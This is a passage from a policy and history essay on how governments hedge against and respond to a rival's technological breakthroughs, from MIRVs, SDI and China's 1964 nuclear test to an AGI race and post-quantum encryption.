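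The Pentagon chose multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The last stage of the missile carries several warheads and changes course slightly between releases to send each one to a different target. MIRVs were cheaper than buying more missiles, and they would be effective even if the Americans had misjudged how the Soviet interceptors worked, as long as there were not too many interceptors.

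Ted Greenwood found in *Making the MIRV* (1975) that Soviet defences were only one reason for the MIRV programme. The Air Force wanted to hit more military targets, the Navy wanted a better submarine missile, and McNamara could use MIRVs to turn down requests for more missiles, so the programme did not depend on the Soviet threat being real.

The first missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to 200 interceptors, later cut to 100, and ruled out the nationwide defence that American planners had feared. The United States kept converting its missiles, and by the late 1970s it had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The number of separate targets its missiles could attack rose from about 1,700 to about 7,000.

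The United States had meanwhile built its own missile defence in North Dakota to protect its missile silos. The House of Representatives voted to close it in October 1975, the day after it became fully operational.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, which gave each side more reason to strike first and more reason to fear that the other would. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 1,000 to destroy about 800, which leaves it with none and its rival with 200. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can fire 667 missiles and aim two warheads at every silo. That destroys about 960, which leaves the attacker with 333 missiles and the rival with 40. Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and 1970,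 said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully in those years.

There was a case for developing MIRVs. Development took about five years, so a government that waited for proof of a nationwide defence might have had no response ready. MIRVs may also have helped bring about the ABM Treaty by showing Soviet leaders that more interceptors would be wasted. But these arguments did not justify deploying them on a thousand missiles after the treaty had removed most of the threat. The Pentagon had not decided beforehand what evidence would make it stop. Testing also made stopping harder, because satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them.

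### The Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to develop defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. Much of the programme, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, concerned lasers and other weapons in space. Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* notes that most writing on SDI has relied almost exclusively on American sources. Podvig reconstructs what the Soviet government did from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

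Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to escape retaliation for a first strike. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet defences that year.

The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess the technology. The group, which included scientists, officers and people from the defence industry, concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov also led a separate group of scientists who worked with Americans and published similar doubts.

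Despite this advice, the Soviet Union tried to match SDI. Internal reports also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry make its case. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two very large programmes, D-20 for missile defences on the ground and SK-1000 for weapons in space. They were meant to create the technical basis for a layered defence by 1995, in case the country needed one, but did not commit it to deploying anything.

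Most of the main projects predated SDI. SK-1000 also covered nearly every Soviet space project of the time, including the Mir space station and navigation satellites. Podvig thinks the industry saw this as a more reliable way to get funding. If so, an analyst in Washington who added up SK-1000's budget would have badly overestimated how much SDI had changed Soviet plans.

One of the projects was Skif, a laser that would attack satellites from orbit. Engineers had worked on it since 1976 but still had no suitable laser. In 1985 the government told them to launch a spacecraft the following year, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. By the time it was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The rocket took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from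 reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

The offset came later. Gorbachev and Reagan failed to agree on missile defence at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Two days after it ended, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the leadership approved two programmes of them in 1987. Soviet officials called this an "asymmetric response". It included:

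- engines that burned for a shorter time, so that a defence would have less time to attack the rising missile
- heat-absorbing material on the missile, and a spin to spread a laser's heat around its body
- decoys, and warheads that could manoeuvre or glide
- missiles that split early in flight into as many as ten separately powered upper stages
- weapons to destroy the satellites on which a space-based defence would depend

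Most of the Soviet countermeasures to missile defence used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Spinning a missile, for example, spreads a laser's heat, so the laser has to shine on it for about three times as long. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, had said in February 1985 that the United States should deploy a defence only if adding to it cost less than overcoming the addition. The Soviet Union designed its programmes to make that condition very difficult to meet.

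The Soviet Union did not deploy the missile countermeasures. Podvig describes them as contingency plans for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. They would also have had to wait for the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s, which was soon enough because SDI was far from deployment. Three of the projects reached flight tests by 1990: a missile system called Albatros, designed to carry a gliding warhead, and two ground-launched anti-satellite weapons. Most of the costly beam-weapon projects had been dropped.

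Podvig rejects the view that SDI helped end the Cold War by showing Soviet leaders that they could not afford to compete. He thinks the programme complicated arms talks, and that Soviet leaders dropped their objections to it in 1987 partly because they had found cheap ways to defeat it. The Kataev papers support him on the military response, but they are weaker evidence about how far the cost of the whole arms race influenced Gorbachev. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) argued that SDI had the opposite effect to the one its supporters wanted, because it led the Soviet Union to start new missile projects. One of these, Albatros, began decades of work that led to Avangard, a gliding warhead that Russia put into service in 2019.

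The Soviet government handled its offset better than the Pentagon had handled MIRVs, because it developed the countermeasures but held most of them back. It was also lucky that its modernisation schedule made waiting easy.

### China's 863 programme

China had even more reason than the Soviet Union to worry about a modest American defence, because it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. Its best-known response, which had little to do with missiles, began on 3 March 1986, when four scientists who had worked on China's nuclear weapons and satellites wrote to the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping. They warned that SDI and Eureka, a new European research programme, would push other countries further ahead in high technology, and that China could not expect to buy what it needed later. Two days later Deng replied that the matter needed a quick decision.

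In November the government approved 10 billion yuan over 15 years, just under $3 billion at the time, for research on biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. The programme's name, 863, stands for the year and month of the letter, March 1986. In *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), Evan Feigenbaum describes an argument over whether the programme should serve military or civilian needs first, which Deng settled in favour of civilian needs.

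The scientists did not need to know whether SDI would work, because the programme would give China people who understood the technology either way. It was partly slow matching and partly a hedge, a protective measure taken before anyone knows whether the threat is real. The programme's space research led to China's crewed space programme, approved in 1992. This approach suits a country with time to spare, but it would not have helped China's missiles get through if the United States had deployed a working defence in the early 1990s.

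### Recovering from a surprise

All of these responses depend on guessing what the rival's technology will become. Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, argues in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies guess badly and should put more effort into recovering quickly from surprises. In his view, they need a doctrine that tolerates dissent and more than one way of fighting, a varied mix of units and equipment, commanders who can improvise, and a fast way to pass on lessons.

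In 1943, German controllers used radar to guide night fighters towards British bombers. On the night of 24 July, British crews attacking Hamburg dropped strips of aluminium foil that filled the radar screens with false echoes, and the British lost only 12 of 791 bombers. The Germans soon sent fighters to hunt freely over the bombed cities by the light of searchlights and fires, a tactic that Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, had tried a few weeks earlier. By early 1944, many night fighters also had a new radar that the foil did not affect. On a raid against Nuremberg that March, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers.

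The recovery depended on work that had begun before the surprise, including Herrmann's experiment. A flexible government therefore still needs to look ahead, but it can prepare several possible responses without knowing which it will need. Recovery also takes time, and one of Finkel's cases, the French army of 1940, failed to recover from the German attack before France had to surrender six weeks later.

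### Riding out a rival's AGI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to absorb a rival's advance in AI. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack does not have to launch them at the first warning.

Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, for example with spare data centres. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, for example by protecting submarines better. These countermeasures are offsets, so Rideout is not purely passive. Unlike mutual assured AI malfunction, it does not rely on threats to sabotage anyone's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders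 with as many options as possible; they do not offer Rideout as a way to win the race or slow it down.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could help a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. He expects accidents, misuse and disruption to reduce the gains from AI, so the country that limits this damage may gain more in the long run. Suppose AI is worth 10 units a year to any country that has it. The leader gets it two years early but loses 4 units a year to accidents, while the follower loses only 2. The leader gains 6 units a year and the follower 8, so the follower's total catches up six years after it gets AI.

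That result depends on the yearly value of AI staying the same. If that value grows by 30 per cent a year after a country gets AGI, the leader's two-year start makes its yearly benefit 1.69 times the follower's before losses. Even though the leader keeps only 60 per cent of its benefit and the follower keeps 80 per cent, the leader still gains about a quarter more each year, and the follower never catches up. In this example, the follower can catch up only if growth is below about 15 per cent a year.

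The main objection to riding out a rival's AGI is that resilience helps a country survive a bad period, but that period never ends if the rival's lead lasts or keeps growing. The leader might also find new weaknesses faster than the follower could fix them. Frelinger and Mueller regard the belief in an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage as a cause of the race and its dangers. They may be right that the belief is dangerous, but riding out a rival's advance works much better if the belief is also false.

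Resilience could still change the incentive to race. In the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use, two countries each choose whether to speed up their AGI work at the expense of safety. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a benefit B from using the technology as it spreads. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. It then gains 0.2 × (A − B), which it has to weigh against the extra risk:

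| | A | B | Gain from speeding up | Cost of extra risk | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place is bad | 100 | 20 | 16 | 10 | Speed up |
| Second place is tolerable | 100 | 60 | 8 | 10 | Do not speed up |

Riding out the advance is a way to raise B, but American resilience raises it only for the United States. Chinese leaders would decide according to what second place would mean for China. Advocates of riding out would also have to persuade officials who think the lead would last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in an exercise about a Chinese AGI programme, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

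### Encryption as a hedge

Post-quantum cryptography already gives governments one large hedge against a rival's breakthrough. It is encryption based on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The US standards body NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an eight-year selection process, although nobody had a machine that could break the old encryption.

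On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their switch to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

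The government was able to respond by speeding up a switch to quantum-resistant encryption that it had already planned. The NSA already had approved algorithms and a deadline of 1 January (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster switch on the day the NSA announced it (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switches from several years away to the first half of 2027. The switch was planned as a hedge against quantum computers, and it turned out to protect against weaknesses that AI found first.

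The American companies that made these discoveries reported them to the US government, which could choose when to tell the public. A rival might make the same discoveries and keep them secret. The weaknesses have always been there, and Anthropic notes that "American labs are not the only research labs." The announcement may also encourage others to look, even though the companies have withheld their methods. The episode is therefore a good test of whether the hedge was ready, but not of how the government would cope if a rival found the weaknesses first.

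The hedge cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. According to a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some secrets will be exposed if the time they have to stay secret plus the time the switch to new encryption will take is longer than the time until a rival can break the old encryption.

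Suppose a rival will be able to break a government's current encryption in eight years, and diplomatic cables have to stay secret for ten. If switching to stronger encryption takes five years, a cable sent just before the switch finishes will be sensitive until year 15, but the rival will be able to read it from year 8, leaving it exposed for seven years. If the switch takes one year, the exposure falls to three years. A cable sent today will still be exposed for two years, however fast the government moves.

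Many devices also check that their basic software is genuine, and the NSA warns that the algorithm behind that check may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so operators may have to replace the hardware. The new encryption could prove weak too, because it also rests on mathematical problems that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be hard. The NSA therefore wants new systems to have enough spare processing power and memory for operators to change the algorithms again.

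## Writing the response before the event

Besides encryption, a government can prepare decisions and public statements in advance. The United States did so for China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964. American officials had been thinking about a Chinese test since 1961. By the day it took place, President Lyndon Johnson had decided against an unprovoked attack and had a statement ready to read.

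### Kennedy's alarm

John Kennedy was alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb before anyone had studied thoroughly what it would change, as Burr and Richelson (2000) point out in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. According to one of his advisers, he thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director, John McCone, that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

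One early idea was to help India test a bomb before China did. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected it because he opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to any more countries. In September 1962 he approved a partly covert publicity campaign instead. It stressed American strength and spread the idea that the Chinese were behind schedule, so that people would greet a test by asking what had taken so long.

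In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. They ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. The chiefs thought force would work better with Soviet approval, but doubted they would get it.

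Kennedy tried anyway. In May Bundy proposed a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who refused to discuss it. At a White House meeting in June, the head of the US arms control agency suggested that with Soviet help the United States could deal with China, if necessary by "an accidental drop on their facilities". Another official at the meeting recorded the remark in a journal (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

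In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban treaty in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. He predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

Four days after Harriman reported this, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. The CIA and Chiang still agreed to set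 up a group to study such raids. In mid-December the Joint Chiefs finished their plan for conventional bombing. It required many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites, according to Burr and Richelson.

### Robert Johnson's studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, spent much of 1963 working out what a Chinese bomb would change. In *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), he concluded that Chinese nuclear weapons would not alter the balance of military power in Asia "for the indefinite future". The officials he consulted from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies broadly agreed.

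Johnson started from the fact that American forces could destroy China, while China could not hit the United States for many years. China's first weapons would also depend on exposed airfields and launch sites. Its leaders would have to assume that major aggression might bring an American attack on those sites, so owning a few bombs could make them more careful. Johnson cited a RAND study in which China had a hundred weapons and used them first, and slightly reinforced American forces in the Pacific could still destroy most of what China had left. The bomb's only direct military value would be to deter a major attack on the Chinese mainland.

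Johnson worried more about the political effects. China's neighbours might conclude that power in Asia was shifting and give in to Chinese pressure, and India might decide to build its own bomb. He therefore wanted the United States to reassure its allies, keep conventional forces that could arrive quickly, and avoid withdrawing troops soon after a test. He also proposed sending a Polaris missile submarine to the Pacific before the test, because sending one afterwards would suggest that Washington took the bomb more seriously than it said.

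All this assumed that Chinese leaders would be prudent, which some officials thought too optimistic. George Rathjens, of the arms control agency, objected that losing two or three large cities would hurt the United States far more than China. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. Johnson's view has held up better, since China kept its missile force fairly small for decades.

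His second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), examined an attack in detail. He thought an attack would stop production for four or five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. American intelligence might also have missed some of the facilities, and if China kept producing weapons after the raid, Washington would have to explain why it had only partly succeeded. Washington would also have trouble justifying an attack to stop a bomb it had been telling everyone not to worry about.

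Johnson did not rule out force altogether. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, though he was unsure it would work. If China committed major aggression, the United States could bomb the nuclear sites as part of a wider military response, which would be easier to justify than a raid on those sites alone.

He had more reason to worry about missed targets than he knew. The study named two production sites, a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The Baotou plant processed uranium and had no plutonium reactor, and Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January. In the month he finished the study, workers at a third site, Jiuquan, made the first nuclear components for the bomb. Even a successful raid on both targets might not have stopped the first test.

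### The decision and the public warning

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met over lunch at the State Department. They agreed it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", but that an attack on the nuclear sites would be possible if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about a joint warning or joint military action, and to send another spy plane over the test site. The president approved all of this the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted, which ended any real prospect of joint action.

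The State Department then turned to the public response. On 26 September, Walt Rostow, who ran the Policy Planning Council, told Rusk that China might conduct a nuclear test on 1 October, the anniversary of its revolution (Rostow 1964, *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test*). He proposed putting a general warning into a speech by a senior figure, telling friendly governments what to expect, and rechecking a statement that officials had cleared in October 1963 and again in May 1964.

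Rostow was most concerned that different parts of the government would contradict each other. A Pentagon official wanted American embassies to describe China's growing stockpile as an ever-increasing threat to the freedom and security of all nations. Rostow thought this greatly overstated the danger and would create the alarm that the government was trying to avoid. He wanted every agency to use the same short list of conclusions.

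The warning eventually came as a statement to reporters rather than a speech. Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, indirectly leaked the news to CBS, and on 29 September the department's spokesman read out a statement from Rusk that a Chinese explosion "might occur in the near future". There was no explosion on 1 October, but this did no harm because Rusk had not given a date.

China exploded its bomb at about 3 a.m. Washington time on 16 October and made the announcement itself. President Johnson read his statement to the press at 1:20 p.m., according to a note to Cline's *Memorandum for the Record*. The text, preserved with the State Department's *Implications of A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, closely follows Robert Johnson's reasoning. The president said that the test was no surprise, that people should not overestimate its military significance,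 and that it would not affect American readiness to help Asian countries against Chinese aggression. He left out the explicit warning the study had proposed, that a Chinese nuclear attack on an Asian country would bring a nuclear response.

Most of Asia stayed calm after the test, and some people there were proud that an Asian country had managed it. The exception was Taiwan, whose leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was shocked and demanded an attack on the Chinese facilities before China could deliver its weapons. Rusk was disappointed that so few governments condemned the test, though Washington had spent two years encouraging them to play it down. There were reports that Indian and Japanese leaders were considering their own nuclear programmes, so the reassurance had done more to prevent panic than to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

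### What the intelligence still got wrong

The US government's preparations worked even though its intelligence was wrong about when China would test a bomb and what material the bomb would use. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and CIA analysts concluded that the test site could be ready within two months. But they predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year, because they did not think it had enough plutonium.

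China's first bomb used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium because every other nuclear power had used it in its first test, and they were right that China lacked it. They also believed that the Lanzhou enrichment plant was far from finished. Robert Johnson's 1963 study, which relied on their estimates, put the start of production there in 1966 at the earliest and more probably in 1968 or 1969. Taiwan's intelligence service reported that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but Washington seems to have ignored the report.

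The analysts found it odd to prepare a test site without a bomb, but reasoned that the site was remote and might take a long time to build. Analysts had reasoned similarly in the 1940s, when they kept their low estimate of Soviet uranium despite the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Whiting, who was not a weapons specialist, thought the Chinese would not have put up a tower unless they meant to use it soon. On 15 October, the day before China tested, the CIA's scientists accepted that a test could come at any time but still allowed for a wait of six to eight months.

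Within four days the Atomic Energy Commission had found uranium-235 in the debris. The president's statement had called the bomb "a crude nuclear device", but officials now considered it quite an accomplishment and thought China would probably become a full nuclear power sooner as a result.

None of this upset the main decisions, because they did not depend on the test date or the bomb material. In September, Rusk had thought that knowing the exact date would make little difference to policy, according to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). An attack would have depended on the material, since the pilots would have needed to know which plant was making it.

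### How close was an attack, and did the studies matter?

In 1988, the historian Gordon Chang first documented that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force. Bundy replied in a book the same year that this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson side with Chang. They cite the request for a bombing plan, the work with Taiwan, and a failed attempt in autumn 1963 to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to check whether the supposed reactor was running. They also show that Bundy himself led much of the effort.

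Bundy was therefore wrong about the planning, but he may have been closer to the truth about intent. Kennedy openly doubted the commando raid, and Burr and Richelson cite no order to attack. They accept that nobody can know what Kennedy would have done had he lived. Franz-Stefan Gady, writing in The Diplomat in 2017, also thinks it unclear how committed the government ever was to a military option.

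The influence of Robert Johnson's studies is just as hard to measure. Rusk liked the first one, and an official on Bundy's staff thought it weakened the case for an attack. In April 1964 Bundy complained that another paper based on Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". Rusk sent the president a short summary soon after. By December officials had apparently made the second study the starting point for any further discussion of an attack, according to *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Rathjens, 1964).

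The decision of 15 September matched Johnson's advice, including the exception for a war that had already begun. But the president had other good reasons for it. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union had already refused to help. The copy of the second study in his presidential library has no marks showing that the president or Bundy read it. Gady concludes that nobody can establish the study's direct effect, though he thinks it strengthened the case against an attack. Johnson's influence is much easier to see in the public response, where the government used his arguments and some of his wording.

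### The parts of a usable plan

An advance plan has to settle at least six things. The American government settled four of them before the Chinese test.

| Part | What it settles | China's test, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts each action | A test for the public statement, and fighting with China for an attack on the nuclear sites |
| Confidence required | How sure officials must be before they act | Nobody set a level |
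| Decision-maker | Who can give the order | The president, who approved his advisers' proposals on 15 September |
| Ordered options | What to try first, and what to hold back | Let China test, seek Soviet cooperation, and attack only if fighting had begun |
| First public statement | What to say, and who says it | Officials cleared a draft a year ahead, and the president read a version of it on the day |
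| Date for review | When officials must look at the plan again | No fixed date |

The confidence officials need before acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a correct warning would prevent all the damage done by a test that takes the public by surprise, and a mistaken warning would do a fifth as much damage. Officials should then warn the public if they think the chance of a test soon is above one in six. If an attack made in error would do ten times as much harm as a justified attack would prevent, they should be at least 91 per cent sure before attacking. Rusk's cautious wording limited the harm a mistaken warning would do, so he could speak while the CIA still expected no test that year.

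A fixed date for review would have been useful in 1964. Officials rechecked the public statement, but analysts repeated the assumption about plutonium from one intelligence estimate to the next for almost four years. A scheduled review could have required them to list the evidence for it and explain what else might account for the tower. After the test, the president appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to recommend ways to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee considered attacking the Chinese facilities and rejected the idea. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) notes that Gilpatric was interested in an attack but other members opposed it.

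The plan also included little about what should follow the first statement. According to the official record in Foreign Relations of the United States, officials decided only after the test that the president should postpone political trips, address the public, and meet congressional leaders and the Cabinet. They still had to work out the order of these steps.

### The case against planning ahead

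Advance plans can be too rigid. American war plans in 1963 assumed that defending a few small Taiwanese-held islands off the Chinese coast might require nuclear attacks on the mainland. Robert Johnson wanted officials to review those plans, because such an attack would be much more dangerous once China could answer with nuclear weapons. He saw a similar problem in publicly threatening to bomb China's nuclear sites if it attacked anyone. The threat would seem to cover an attack on these islands, and the United States might not want to carry it out in that case.

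Plans written in advance can also leak. In the autumn of 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from getting the bomb by whatever means necessary. Officials in Beijing could have read this and strengthened the air defences around their nuclear sites. The approach to Moscow stayed secret for longer. A former congressman described it in a radio broadcast in August 1967, which Reuters reported in *China’s Nuclear Plants Alleged U.S. Plan Of Destruction*. A leak in 1963 might have embarrassed Khrushchev in front of other communist governments, and that risk was one reason for him to refuse such talks.

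Governments can also plan for a different event from the one that occurs. American officials prepared for China to test a plutonium bomb, but it tested a uranium one, though the difference mattered little. Johnson warned that an early Chinese missile test could shock Asian countries more than the bomb, and asked for the publicity campaign to cover missiles as well. The bomb test also came in the same week that Khrushchev fell from power and Britain elected a new government, so the president had to address all three events in his televised speech two days after the test.

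Johnson also identified a problem that is harder to solve. Before the event, officials may not accept that a costly measure is necessary, "yet after the event action may lose its value." The 1964 plan mostly avoided this problem because it required little beyond reassurance and restraint. Officials would have found it much harder to agree in advance on something expensive, such as large new forces.

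Eisenhower answered such objections by saying that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and the events of 1964 support him fairly well. Rostow's idea of a warning in a speech was not carried out, but the State Department could issue a statement three days after his memorandum because it already had the analysis and people who knew the subject. The government never used its bombing plan either, but it learned from studying an attack in detail how little one would achieve.

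Still, part of this success came from the plan itself. The president needed a text within hours, and the plan provided one that several agencies had already approved, which general familiarity with the problem would not have done. But planning does little for people who take no part in it or do not believe it. Kennedy probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study, and Chiang Kai-shek had played down American and Taiwanese forecasts of an early test. After the test, American officials had to go to Taipei to explain to him in person why he should stay calm.

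## Warnings and negotiation with the rival

President Johnson aimed his statement on China's nuclear test mainly at Americans and their allies. A government can also try to change what the rival does by announcing a line it must not cross, revealing or hiding what the government knows, promising restraint, or opening a channel for talks. The United States did all of these with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis.

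The main type of missile in Cuba, the R-12, had been in service since 1959, and only the missiles' location surprised American leaders. The Cuban missile crisis is therefore good evidence about warnings and bargaining, but weak evidence about how governments recognise a new technology.

### Telling Moscow what Washington knew

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defense, told a group of business leaders in Virginia that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. He said the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. A month earlier, the CIA had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles so far that the missile gap disappeared. Gilpatric did not mention the satellites that had photographed the Soviet sites.

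Nikita Khrushchev had been using his supposed lead in missiles to press the United States, Britain and France to leave West Berlin. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that Soviet leaders already knew the Americans were ahead, and were frightened because the Americans now knew it too and the bluff no longer worked. Khrushchev had dropped his latest deadline over Berlin four days before the speech, so the speech did not cause that decision.

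The speech may have helped to bring about the Cuban crisis. Seven months later, in May 1962, Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. Intercontinental missiles were slow and expensive to build, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones, and the plan was to put 40 launchers for them in Cuba. That would have greatly increased the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States.

In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason for sending the missiles. This is plausible, since the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. But Khrushchev also wrote that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power. The case that Gilpatric's speech influenced his decision rests on timing and motive, and Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had.

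Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use a mathematical model to study when a state should reveal a secret military capability in a crisis. They wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. An aggressor and a defender bargain without knowing each other's full strength, and the model gives three reasons to reveal:

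- to put pressure on the rival without moving forces
- to restrain a rival who is willing to take large risks
- to make up for setbacks in a war elsewhere that have made the state look weak

In each case the rival raises its estimate of the state's strength and has more reason to back down. But a rival that learns of a weapon early can copy it or find a defence.

Suppose a state would lose 50 units in a war, and a secret weapon would reduce that loss by 10, or by only 4 if revealing it gave the rival time to prepare. If the chance of war is 30 per cent while the weapon stays secret, the expected loss is 12. Revealing the weapon reduces the expected loss only if it lowers the chance of war below about 26 per cent.

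Gilpatric's speech comes closest to the first of the CSIS reasons, although it revealed what American intelligence knew more than any new weapon. If the speech did influence the Cuban decision, it suggests that a rival that learns its weakness is public may give way in the current dispute and then look for a quick way to catch up.

### Drawing the line

Soviet military cargoes had been arriving in Cuba since mid-July 1962. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed eight anti-aircraft missile sites there. Republican senators were accusing the administration of hiding a Soviet missile base, and Kennedy wanted to speak before news of the photographs leaked. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes a transcript of the 4 September meeting at which his advisers argued over what he should say.

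The State Department drafted a warning that a "significant offensive capability" in Cuba would justify immediate action. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, pointed out that Cuba already had 16 fighter planes that someone could call offensive. He worried that Congress would use a firm statement to pressure the president "unless we know exactly what we're going to do".

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted a statement that named surface-to-surface missiles, and he wanted to decide then whether they would justify a blockade or an invasion. He thought the Soviets would find it much harder to send missiles after such a statement. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, preferred general language. He feared that naming nuclear missiles would cause panic, and he did not want to make sending them a matter of prestige for Soviet leaders.

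They also disagreed about whether the United States would have to act if missiles came. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said a preliminary study had left him feeling that it would not, but Rusk thought it would.

Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba* (1962) gave each side of the argument part of what it wanted. It named the missiles without saying how the United States would respond to them. Kennedy said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" in Cuba, but warned, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

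On 11 September the Soviet government announced that the weapons it was sending to Cuba were purely defensive and that it had no need to base missiles abroad. Two days later Kennedy told reporters that military action was not justified at present. But if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union, he said, the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies.

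The government had declared this policy without agreeing on how it would respond. The armed forces had plans to bomb and invade Cuba, and on 2 October McNamara told them to prepare for several contingencies, including the arrival of Soviet offensive weapons. But the president and his advisers had still not decided which plan, if any, they would use.

### The estimate and the missing photographs

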